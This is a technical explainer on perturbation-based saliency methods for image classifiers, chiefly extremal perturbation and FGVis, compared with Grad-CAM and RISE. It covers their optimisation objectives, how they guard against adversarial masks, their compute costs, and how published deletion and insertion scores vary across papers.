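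RISE takes much more computing time than Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. RISE needs 4,000 or 8,000 forward passes per image, or 400 million for ResNet50 on the full ImageNet validation set. Fel and colleagues reduce this number by spreading the masks evenly over the possible patterns instead of drawing them at random, and by letting masks partly dim a region instead of only showing or hiding it. They report maps as good as or better than those of existing methods with half the forward passes or fewer.

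Grad-CAM runs the classifier on the intact photograph and gives the same map every time, but its gradients capture only the effect of small changes around that photograph. RISE measures the effect of large changes, but its maps are somewhat random, and it runs the classifier on half-hidden images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Its masks dim pixels to the same grey that the deletion test uses, so RISE ranks pixels by much the same kind of damage that the test then scores it on. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE beat Grad-CAM on both tests and both networks.

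## How do extremal perturbation and FGVis work?

Whereas RISE averages thousands of random masks, extremal perturbation and FGVis search for a good one. They start from one mask, calculate how a small change in each mask value would affect the class score, adjust the mask accordingly, and repeat this hundreds of times. Both build on meaningful perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*.

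### The deletion and preservation games

As in RISE, a mask $m$ keeps a pixel where its value is 1 and replaces it where its value is 0, and values in between mix the original colour with the replacement. Let $m \otimes x$ be the image $x$ after masking, and let $f_c$ be the classifier's score for class $c$, here the softmax probability. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a Gaussian blur as replacements, and used the blur for most of their maps.

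The deletion game is the search for a small region whose removal makes the class score fall:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(m \otimes x)$$

The first term adds up how much of each pixel the mask removes and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. The second term is the score that remains. The best mask removes pixels only where doing so lowers the score by more than $\lambda$ per pixel.

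The preservation game is the search for a small region that keeps the class score high when the rest of the image goes:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(m \otimes x)$$

In the preservation game, the penalty applies to the pixels that are kept. The preservation and deletion games can give different answers for the same photograph. If it shows two goldfish and either one is enough for the classifier, the preservation solution with the lowest penalty keeps one fish, while any solution to the deletion game has to remove both.

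Gradient descent solves both games approximately. At each step, a forward pass gives the score of the masked image and a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every mask value. The algorithm then moves the values slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Fong and Vedaldi take 300 steps.

Because the result is an edit to the photograph, anyone can check it by applying the edit and running the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi did this for a picture of a truck. An older method, contrastive excitation backprop, had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box around the area their own mask marked lowered it sharply. In a photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. They attribute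 this to ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" photographs containing more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at.

### Why an unconstrained mask produces adversarial evidence

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes chosen to alter the prediction, even though a person may see no difference. These changes are usually found by following the gradient of a class score, which is also how both games find their masks. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* makes the connection explicit. An explanation is often defined as the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, and for a classifier that change is an adversarial perturbation.

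Part of the trouble is the number of inputs. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 photograph, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight would be invisible, but it would raise the score by about 15, enough to give almost any class the highest score. A mask allows less freedom than this because it can move a pixel only towards its replacement value, but it still allows plenty if it can move every pixel by a different amount.

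Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that made the classifier miss the right answer by adding patterns that were never in the photographs. One, which used a constant replacement colour, left a pole intact and added sharp-edged patterns to the sky. The other added swirls along the rim of a cup. Constant colours and noise are especially prone to producing such patterns because they create strong contrasts, which is the main argument for using blur instead.

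Their remedy is to restrict the mask. They optimise only 28 by 28 values and enlarge the result eightfold with some blurring. They also shift the alignment of mask and image by a few pixels at random, so that the effect can't depend on an exact fit, and they add a charge for abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The objective for the deletion game then has three terms:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_c(m \otimes x_\tau)\right]$$

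These are the area removed, the roughness of the mask and the class score, averaged over random shifts $\tau$.

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the restricted masks still relied on artefacts. They blurred the masks further, reduced them to on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three replacements. The class score fell quickly with all three, including noise and constant colour, which the search had not used. A mask that depended on fine texture would probably have failed this test, so the restrictions seem to work reasonably well.

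The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, however, have to be chosen by judgement, because area, roughness and probability have no common unit. Raising $\lambda_1$ shrinks the mask and raising $\lambda_2$ smooths it, but either change can make the mask less effective at lowering the class score. Fong and Vedaldi used $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ for most of their maps and $10^{-3}$ for their localisation tests. If two masks were made with different weights, it is hard to tell whether they differ because of the classifier or the weights.

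### Extremal perturbation: fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off. They choose an area first and then look for the best mask of that size:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} f_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the image to keep, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. The score $f_c$ is now the logit instead of the probability. Because area and smoothness are fixed, the method optimises only the class score.

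This version is the preservation game, which Fong and colleagues use by default. In the deletion game, they minimise the score of the image outside the mask, and in a hybrid version they maximise the difference between the scores inside and outside it.

The replacement is again a Gaussian blur, and the mask value sets its strength at each pixel, from no blur at 1 to the maximum at 0. In Facebook's published implementation, *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the maximum blur has a standard deviation of 20 pixels. The code makes eight copies of the image with increasing blur and interpolates between them.

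#### The area penalty

Gradient descent needs mask values that can change gradually, so the mask cannot consist of strict zeros and ones during the search. Fong and colleagues therefore relax it to values between 0 and 1 and add a penalty that pushes it back towards an on-off mask of the right size. They sort all the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with an ideal list $r_a$, which has zeros first and then a fraction $a$ of ones:

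$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

For a mask of ten pixels and a target area of 20 per cent, $r_a$ has eight zeros and two ones. A mask that sets every pixel to 0.2 matches the target total, but its penalty is 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6. A mask with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and six zeros has the same total and a penalty of 0.1. The penalty thus controls the area and favours pixel values near 0 or 1.

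Sorting only rearranges the values, so the program can pass each value's gradient back to the pixel that value came from, as Fong and colleagues explain in their supplement. In the example, the penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0. The gradient of the class score also raises some values and lowers others, so the two highest can change.

The full objective is $f_c(m \otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m)$. This reintroduces a weight, $\lambda$, but a less troublesome one. Fong and colleagues make $\lambda$ very large, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the search, so that the mask has to meet the target area almost exactly. Once $\lambda$ is that large, its exact value should have little effect on the resulting mask.

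#### Smooth masks by max-convolution

Convolution, the usual way to smooth a mask, replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which also flattens peaks. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a row of mask values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The mask no longer keeps any pixel fully, which conflicts with the area penalty.

Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value in the neighbourhood instead of the average:

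$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the mask before smoothing and $k$ is a kernel with the value 1 at its centre. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the same row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, so the peak stays at 1. Fong and colleagues prove that the smoothed mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does, so the choice of kernel guarantees a minimum smoothness. In practice they use a softened maximum, because a strict one would pass the gradient back to only one value.

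For a 224 by 224 image, the published code optimises a 32 by 32 grid of values spaced 7 pixels apart. Each value produces a disc with a soft edge and a flat top about 21 pixels wide. The flat top is the smallest region that extremal perturbation can keep fully, and its width is between the cell sizes of the last grids in VGG16 (16 pixels) and ResNet50 (32 pixels). However, extremal perturbation can place that region more precisely than Grad-CAM can.

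### The smallest sufficient area

Each search gives the best mask for one area. To find out how much of the image the classifier needs, Fong and colleagues repeat the search for several areas and take the smallest one that reaches the score of the intact photograph:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(m_a \otimes x) \ge f_c(x)\}$$

The mask $m_{a^*}$ is the extremal perturbation. The standard settings use VGG16 and target the correct class of the photograph. For each mask area (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent), the optimisation runs for 1,600 iterations, starting from a mask that keeps everything.

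A mostly blurred photograph can match the original score because some parts of an image lower the class score, and blurring them raises it. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image sharp gave a higher score than keeping all of it sharp. Blurring the best 20 per cent and leaving the rest sharp gave a score about as low as blurring the whole image.

In principle, no mask smaller than an extremal mask can reach the original score. In practice, gradient descent may stop at a local optimum and miss a smaller mask that does. The claim also covers only smooth masks, so a much smaller number of scattered pixels might work just as well. The search chooses from six areas, so a result of 20 per cent means only that 20 per cent was enough and 10 per cent was not.

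Fong and colleagues also tested whether the score rises steadily with the mask's area. For areas below $a^*$, a larger mask scored at least as high as a smaller one on 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images. They conclude, plausibly, that the network mostly accumulates evidence as more of the object appears, but the test is lenient. If they used the six standard areas, an image with an $a^*$ of 5 or 10 per cent has at most one smaller area, so it passes automatically with nothing to compare. Above $a^*$ the pattern must sometimes break, because if a region scores higher than the whole photograph, the score has to fall as the mask grows to cover everything.

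The supplement compares these masks with those from meaningful perturbation on 60 photographs. The older masks always formed a single connected patch, even when the picture showed several objects of the class, while the new ones could mark objects separately. Some of the older masks also missed the object altogether. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the older masks came from GoogLeNet and the new ones from VGG16, but fixing the area seems to make the search more stable.

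### From near-binary masks to a ranking

Deletion and insertion require a ranking of all the pixels, which a near-binary mask doesn't provide. At an area of 10 per cent, about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels have values close to 1 and the other 45,000 or so have values close to 0. The small differences within each group come mostly from the soft edges of the mask.

The pointing game needs a single highest point, so Fong and colleagues combined several extremal perturbation masks for each PASCAL photograph. They added up masks covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the image, so a pixel kept by all four scores 4 and a pixel kept only by the largest scores 1. They then blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9 per cent of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for an image of 224 by 224. On VGG16, the resulting maps were correct in 88.0 per cent of cases, compared with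 86.9 for RISE and 86.6 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM led with 90.4 per cent, compared with 88.9 for extremal perturbation.

The summed map is good enough for finding one point, but less satisfactory as a full ranking of pixels. Before the blur, it has little more than five distinct levels, and at least half of the image, often close to 80 per cent, scores near zero. The blur ranks these pixels by their distance from the marked region, regardless of their effect on the classifier's output. Researchers who run deletion or insertion on extremal perturbation also have to choose which mask areas to sum and how strongly to blur the result, so two of them could get different scores from the same masks.

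### FGVis: a mask value for every pixel and colour

Coarse, smooth masks limit adversarial evidence, but they cannot follow fine details such as the wires of a fence. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduced FGVis to capture such details. FGVis gives the red, green and blue value of each pixel its own mask value, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 mask values, compared with 784 in meaningful perturbation and 1,024 in the published code for extremal perturbation.

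The replacement value is zero, the mid-grey that the deletion test also uses, so the masked image is the product $m \cdot x$. Wagner and colleagues chose it partly because it looks clean and partly because it contains little information about any class. They measured that information by the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest (6.91 for 1,000 classes) when every class has the same probability. On VGG16, a plain grey image had an entropy of 6.31, while photographs blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels averaged 4.83 and intact photographs 1.06. On ResNet50 the figures were 5.09, 3.22 and 0.67. So the classifier still favours some classes much more on a blurred photograph than on a grey image. But even grey is not neutral for ResNet50, since an entropy of 5.09 corresponds to probability spread evenly over about 160 classes, compared with about 550 for VGG16.

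For the preservation game, FGVis minimises

$$-\log p_c(m \cdot x) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability. The second term is the sparsity term, which makes the mask keep as few values as possible. For the deletion game it minimises

$$p_c(m \cdot x) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

and the sparsity term now rewards a mask that leaves most of the photograph alone. There is no smoothness term in either formula.

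Both searches start from a mask of ones, with a little random noise. Wagner and colleagues also run them from a mask close to zero, so that they start from a grey image and add pixels. They call these versions the generation game (for preservation) and the repression game (for deletion), and the results are similar to those from a mask of ones. Deletion gives sparser maps than preservation, probably because a small change to the image is enough to make a classifier confuse one breed of dog with another, whereas recognising the breed takes a fair amount of evidence.

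To set the weight $\lambda$, FGVis tries up to 13 values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-10}$, with 500 iterations for each, and in the deletion game it stops when the predicted class changes. For the deletion benchmark, Wagner and colleagues tried at most four values and stopped once the class probability fell below 2 per cent of its original value. They then averaged the mask over the three colour channels to rank the pixels. Because the mask comes from the deletion game with grey as the replacement, the search optimises something very close to what the benchmark measures.

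#### What the finer masks show

Separate mask values for each colour can show whether a classifier relies on colour. In maps for VGG16, yellow dominated the explanations of school buses, while the explanations of minivans consisted mainly of edges and did not consistently keep the car's colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this without the maps by swapping the colour channels of the photographs. Of 42 school buses that VGG16 had recognised, only 8.3 per cent kept their label on average, compared with 83.3 per cent of 21 minivans. The samples are small, but the difference is so large that the maps very likely reflect how VGG16 uses colour for these classes.

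Fine detail also helps with small targets. Wagner and colleagues used FGVis to locate signs of diabetic eye disease in 89 photographs of the retina and compared the results with an earlier study that used the coarser CAM. When a region had to overlap the doctors' markings by half to count as a detection, FGVis detected red small dots, which may cover only a few pixels, in 86 per cent of the images that contained them, compared with 50 per cent for CAM. CAM did better on the larger haemorrhages, with 97.2 per cent against 90.5 for FGVis.

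Some of the detail in the masks reflects the network's architecture. Masks for ResNet50 have a grid-like pattern, which is faintly visible even outside the object, and masks for VGG16 often highlight pixels at the border of the image. Wagner and colleagues leave explaining the grid to future research. It might faithfully show how unevenly ResNet50 samples its input, or be an artefact of the gradients.

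### The gradient filter

FGVis sets a separate mask value for every pixel and colour, without smoothing, so it could easily produce adversarial evidence. Wagner and colleagues prevent this by restricting the classifier's internal activations instead of the mask. They treat each neuron, meaning one channel at one position, as a feature detector. If the masked image activates a neuron more strongly than the original photograph did, the mask has introduced or strengthened a feature.

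In a network with ReLU activations, which are never negative, the condition for each neuron $i$ is

$$0 \le h_i(m \cdot x) \le h_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is its activation. The filter works towards this condition during the backward pass. At every ReLU it lets the gradient through if the neuron is within its limit and sets it to zero otherwise:

$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} \bar{\gamma}_i & \text{if } h_i(m \cdot x) \le h_i(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } h_i(m \cdot x) > h_i(x) \end{cases}$$

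Here $\bar\gamma_i$ is the gradient that arrives at the neuron and $\gamma_i$ is the gradient that continues towards the image. Suppose a neuron that responds to wheels had an activation of 2.0 on the original photograph. If its activation on the masked image is 1.2, the search can still use it to adjust the mask, but at 2.6 it has no influence until other changes bring it down. A neuron that was inactive on the original has a limit of zero, so it has no influence on the search while it is active.

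The filter applies to every layer except the final classification layer and has no settings to tune. It doesn't change the forward pass, so the unmodified classifier always computes the probability for the masked image, but the limits are not strict for the same reason. A neuron can overshoot its limit in one step. The filter then blocks its gradient in both directions, so the search can't directly bring it back. Wagner and colleagues considered clipping the activations, which would have enforced the limits exactly but changed the network they were trying to explain.

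#### The defence test

To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues tried to produce explanations for classes that were not in the picture. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier recognised with a probability of at least 0.995, and for each one they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. They then ran the generation game without the sparsity term, which makes the target as easy as possible to reach. In a second version, they started from a single black image and tried 998 classes in turn. The table gives the percentage of searches that produced the target class.

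| Classifier | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

Without the filter, the search could make the classifier label a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a "limousine" with a probability of 1 by greying out parts of the image. It could also produce any class using shades between black and grey. With the filter, it succeeded on only two photographs, both with low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that these contained some real evidence for the target class.

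This is strong evidence that the filter stops the search from introducing objects that are not in the image, but weaker evidence about the maps that FGVis produces for the deletion test. For those maps, the search tries to lower the class probability, and the filter lets any activation fall by any amount. A few grey specks on an object's outline might suppress the small edge detectors in the early layers without exceeding the filter's limits. The probability would drop, but perhaps because the classifier handles specks badly rather than because its decision depended on those pixels. Wagner and colleagues report that most of the pixels FGVis highlights lie on edges, which is consistent with both explanations. The test with absent classes cannot distinguish between them.

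The agama example also shows why a small mask is not necessarily a good one. For the correct class, the mask was much sparser without the filter than with it, presumably because a few artificial structures affected the classifier as much as many real pixels.

Other researchers have instead given the mask even less freedom. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) argue that masks with many free values can still reach adversarial solutions, and that smoothing a coarse mask, as extremal perturbation does, reduces fidelity. They describe the region by a single closed curve around a movable centre, which takes only a few numbers. On 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, their measure of faithfulness was lower for the curves (0.050) than for extremal perturbation (0.091). On a second network, DINO, it was higher for the curves (0.045) than for extremal perturbation (−0.052).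 All four values are close to zero, so they don't settle how much freedom a mask should have. The curves also fit long, thin objects poorly.

### Gradients and perturbations in one method

Extremal perturbation and FGVis both perturb the input and use gradients, although papers often treat these as two separate categories of attribution method. Like RISE, they alter the image and observe the classifier's output, but they choose each alteration by following a gradient, which RISE never computes.

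The link to gradient maps is quite direct. If the replacement value is zero and the mask starts as all ones, the gradient of the score with respect to the mask is

$$\left.\frac{\partial f_c(m \cdot x)}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = \nabla f_c(x) \cdot x$$

This is the ordinary gradient of the score multiplied by the pixel values, itself a simple attribution map. The first step of the search therefore depends only on small changes around the photograph, much as Grad-CAM does. Later steps compute new gradients on images that the mask has already altered, so the search gradually accounts for large changes. Fong and Vedaldi describe their method as iterated gradients for this reason.

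The labels "white box" and "black box" don't classify these methods clearly either. The documentation for TorchRay, Facebook's library containing the code for extremal perturbation, lists the method among the black-box perturbation methods, but a footnote adds that such methods fall between the two categories because they need gradients. It is more useful to compare the access each method requires. Extremal perturbation needs more than RISE because it uses the gradient of the output with respect to the image, but it doesn't need access to the inner layer that Grad-CAM uses. FGVis needs the activations of every layer and control over the backward pass, so it depends on the network's internals more than Grad-CAM does, although Wagner and colleagues count it as a perturbation method.

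### What each map costs

The number of passes through the classifier roughly measures how much compute each method needs. The counts for Grad-CAM and RISE come from the settings of Selvaraju and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues, respectively. Each iteration of extremal perturbation or FGVis takes one forward and one backward pass, so we multiply the number of iterations by the number of areas for extremal perturbation and by the number of $\lambda$ values for FGVis. The last column counts a backward pass as equal to a forward pass, which is about right when the program computes gradients for the image and not for the network's weights.

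| Method and setting | Forward passes | Backward passes | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 (partial) | under 2 |
| RISE, VGG16 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| RISE, ResNet50 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Extremal perturbation, six areas | 9,600 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| Extremal perturbation, four areas for a summed map | 6,400 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| FGVis, default search | up to 6,500 | up to 6,500 | up to 13,000 |
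| FGVis, deletion benchmark | up to 2,000 | up to 2,000 | up to 4,000 |

The figures for extremal perturbation assume 1,600 iterations per area, as in the paper. The published code runs 800 by default, which halves the figures, and it processes all the areas in one batch. RISE's masks are independent, so a large enough machine can run them all at once, whereas a search must run its iterations in sequence. The totals don't reflect this practical advantage of RISE.

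## What scores have been published for the four methods?

No published study appears to have tested Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbation and FGVis under one protocol on any network. The scores come from separate papers that used different photographs and replacement values, and sometimes different networks. These papers usually omit FGVis, and none seem to report deletion or insertion scores for any of the four methods on ResNet34.

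Petsiuk and colleagues scored Grad-CAM and RISE in 2018, and Wagner and colleagues added a deletion score for FGVis in 2019. Elliott, Law and Russell tested extremal perturbation alongside Grad-CAM and RISE for the 2021 version of *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Englebert and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and RISE again in 2022. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues also tested both in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), to find out whether maps that people can't read would score as well. The latest ResNet50 run is in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), in which Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM but not the other three.

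| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Images | Replacement (deletion / insertion) | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | validation set | grey / blur | Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018 |
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | validation set | grey / blur | Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018 |
| ResNet50 | FGVis | 0.0644 | – | validation set | grey / – | Wagner and colleagues, 2019 |
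| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.65 | 2,000 | blur / blur | Englebert and colleagues, 2022 |
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.28 | 0.67 | 2,000 | blur / blur | Englebert and colleagues, 2022 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.223 | 0.684 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.091 | 0.769 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.630 | 5,000 | – | Kowsar and colleagues, 2026 |
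| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.687 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
| ResNet101 | RISE | 0.150 | 0.788 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.1087 | 0.6149 | validation set | grey / blur | Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.0980 | 0.6663 | validation set | grey / blur | Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018 |
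| VGG16 | FGVis | 0.0636 | – | validation set | grey / – | Wagner and colleagues, 2019 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.58 | 2,000 | blur / blur | Englebert and colleagues, 2022 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.18 | 0.62 | 2,000 | blur / blur | Englebert and colleagues, 2022 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.118 | 0.614 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.099 | 0.755 | detection test set, sample | – | Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 |
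| VGG19bn | Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 | 5,000 | grey / blur | Elliott and colleagues, 2021 |
| VGG19bn | Extremal perturbation | 0.16 | 0.62 | 5,000 | grey / blur | Elliott and colleagues, 2021 |
| VGG19bn | RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 | 5,000 | grey / blur | Elliott and colleagues, 2021 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. A dash means the figure or setting was not reported with the scores. VGG19bn is a deeper VGG with 19 layers of learned weights and batch normalisation, which rescales the responses inside the network.

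### The 2018 comparison

In the first comparison, RISE beats Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.0156 on ResNet50 and 0.0107 on VGG16, and on insertion by about 0.05 on both. Because RISE draws its masks at random, Petsiuk and colleagues ran it three times and report the standard deviation between runs. The largest is 0.0025, for deletion on VGG16, so random variation in the masks does not explain RISE's lead.

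The comparison also included a sliding window and LIME, which are not among the four methods. The sliding window covers a 64 by 64 pixel patch at a time and records the change in probability. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a linear model to the results. RISE ranked first in all four columns, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and the sliding window. On VGG16, however, RISE led LIME by only 0.0034 on deletion (0.0980 against 0.1014), not much more than the variation between runs of RISE.

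RISE also used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, far more than LIME's 1,000 samples or the 441 positions of a window that moves 8 pixels at a time. In Sakowicz's later tests on ResNet50, cutting RISE from 4,000 masks to 1,000 worsened its deletion score by 0.007, half of its 2018 lead over LIME on that network. Pihlgren and Främling found almost no difference between the RISE and LIME formulas when both used the same large number of masks. The 2018 figures are therefore decent evidence for RISE as Petsiuk and colleagues configured it, but weaker evidence for its formula.

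Insertion scores are better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but all four methods have higher, and so worse, deletion scores on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, without separating the two tests, and attribute this to its being the better classifier. Wagner and colleagues also saw a slightly higher deletion score on ResNet50 for FGVis, and suggest that the network gives higher softmax probabilities on average. This makes sense, because a more confident classifier raises the whole curve in both tests, which helps the insertion score and hurts the deletion score. A deletion score of 0.10 on one network and 0.12 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first map is more faithful.

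### Where FGVis's lead comes from

FGVis's deletion score is 40 per cent lower than RISE's on ResNet50 and 35 per cent lower on VGG16. But Wagner and colleagues ran only FGVis and took the scores for every other method from Petsiuk and colleagues, so their comparison assumes that both groups ran the deletion test in the same way.

The known difference is step size. Wagner and colleagues removed 0.25 per cent of the pixels at a time for the first 100 steps and 1 per cent for the remaining 75, whereas the listing in *RISE* uses equal steps. Finer steps give a slightly lower score because the trapezoid rule overestimates the area under a curve that drops steeply and then levels off.

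The pixel-removal schedule has too small an effect to explain FGVis's lead. Suppose the class probability starts at 0.9 and decays exponentially, with an exact area of 0.064 under the curve. Removing 1 per cent of the pixels at a time would raise the measured area by about 0.2 per cent. Step size alone could raise FGVis's 0.0644 to RISE's 0.1076 only if each step removed more than a fifth of the image.

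The networks may also differ. Petsiuk and colleagues downloaded theirs from the PyTorch model zoo, a public collection of trained networks. Wagner and colleagues list the colour channels in the order blue, green, red, which is usual for models from Caffe, an older software framework, but not for PyTorch models. This is only weak evidence that they used different weights, but the possibility matters because two trained copies of ResNet50 can differ in confidence and therefore in deletion score.

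A bigger limitation is that Wagner and colleagues scored FGVis only against methods that produce coarse maps: Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME and the sliding window. They attribute FGVis's lead to its finer detail. That is probably right, but it makes other methods that score single pixels the more relevant comparison, and they compared FGVis with those only by eye. In the 2026 run by Kowsar and colleagues, six pixel-level gradient methods had deletion scores between 0.038 and 0.063 on ResNet50, all below FGVis's 0.0644. The two sets of scores come from different test programs, so they don't establish that those methods would beat FGVis, but they do suggest that 0.0644 is an ordinary score for a fine-grained map.

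FGVis also appears to have no published insertion score on either network. Its advantage is on the test that its own search comes closest to optimising.

### Three of the methods on one network

The closest to a four-way comparison is by Elliott, Law and Russell, who tested every method except FGVis. They confirm that they used VGG19bn for these tests, so their scores are not for VGG16 or a ResNet. They used the code released by Petsiuk and colleagues for RISE and for the deletion and insertion metrics, and TorchRay's versions of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation with standard settings. They therefore tested all three methods on the same 5,000 validation photographs with the same replacement values, which makes this a cleaner comparison than any that relies on scores copied from other papers.

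Grad-CAM and RISE scored nearly the same. Grad-CAM had the better deletion score (0.11 against 0.12) and RISE had the better insertion score (0.65 against 0.64). Because the scores are given to only two decimals, each difference could be anywhere from near zero to near 0.02.

Extremal perturbation scored worse than both, slightly on insertion (0.62) and clearly on deletion (0.16). Part of the gap may come from turning its near-binary masks into a ranking. Deletion is sensitive to the order in which the first pixels are removed, so a mask could mark the right region and still get a mediocre score.

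The same table includes a control map that doesn't use the classifier. Elliott, Law and Russell made it by measuring how much each pixel changes when the photograph is blurred, which picks out edges and fine texture. It scored 0.14 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion, which is better than extremal perturbation on deletion and only 0.03 worse on insertion. A deletion score of 0.16 on these photographs is therefore not enough to show that a map is faithful to the classifier.

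A second study, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), covers the same three methods on more networks. It averages the ranks of eight methods over ten networks, five with ordinary training and five trained on adversarial images to make them harder to fool. Grad-CAM and RISE had the best average ranks, with extremal perturbation close behind. Meaningful perturbation, which extremal perturbation and FGVis both build on, came last. The paper recommends Grad-CAM for an arbitrary network, partly because it is fast.

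That result is more favorable to extremal perturbation than the VGG19bn figures are. However, an average rank doesn't show the size of the gaps between methods, since a method ranks third whether it misses second by 0.001 or by 0.04. The average also combines results from two kinds of training. Extremal perturbation does not beat Grad-CAM or RISE overall in either study, but the studies differ on whether it is far behind them.

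### The same method in different papers

RISE's deletion score on ResNet50 is 0.1076 in the original paper, 0.28 in the run by Englebert and colleagues, and 0.091 in the run by Chowdhury and colleagues. The difference between the highest and lowest scores, 0.189, is twelve times RISE's 2018 lead over Grad-CAM on the same network and more than four times FGVis's lead over RISE.

Random selection of images cannot explain differences this large. Kowsar and colleagues report a spread of 0.14 for Grad-CAM's deletion scores on ResNet50, apparently the standard deviation across images. With that spread, the average score has a standard error of about 0.003 for 2,000 randomly chosen images and 0.002 for 5,000. Randomness in the methods cannot explain the differences either, because Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50 ranges from 0.1232 to 0.31 even though the method involves no randomness.

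The replacement value is the likely cause of the highest scores. Englebert and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them only mildly. They set the blur's standard deviation to 5 pixels, but the kernel extends only 5 pixels in each direction, so the effective standard deviation is closer to 3. Even when every pixel has been replaced, the input is a soft but often recognisable photograph, and the curve never comes near zero.

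Measurements by Wagner and colleagues support this. For photographs blurred with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the average entropy of the output was 4.08 on VGG16 and 2.38 on ResNet50, equivalent to probability spread evenly over about 59 and 11 classes. ResNet50's predictions therefore remain much more confident on blurred photographs. If blur raises the scores, the increase should be larger on ResNet50, and it is. RISE's deletion score is 2.6 times the 2018 figure on ResNet50 and 1.8 times on VGG16, and for Grad-CAM the factors are 2.5 and 1.7.

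Replacing removed pixels with black seems to lower scores instead. Bodria and colleagues, who used black, report a deletion score of 0.044 for RISE on ImageNet, less than half of either 2018 figure. Their classifier may account for some of the difference, so this is weaker evidence than the agreement between the blur results and the entropies.

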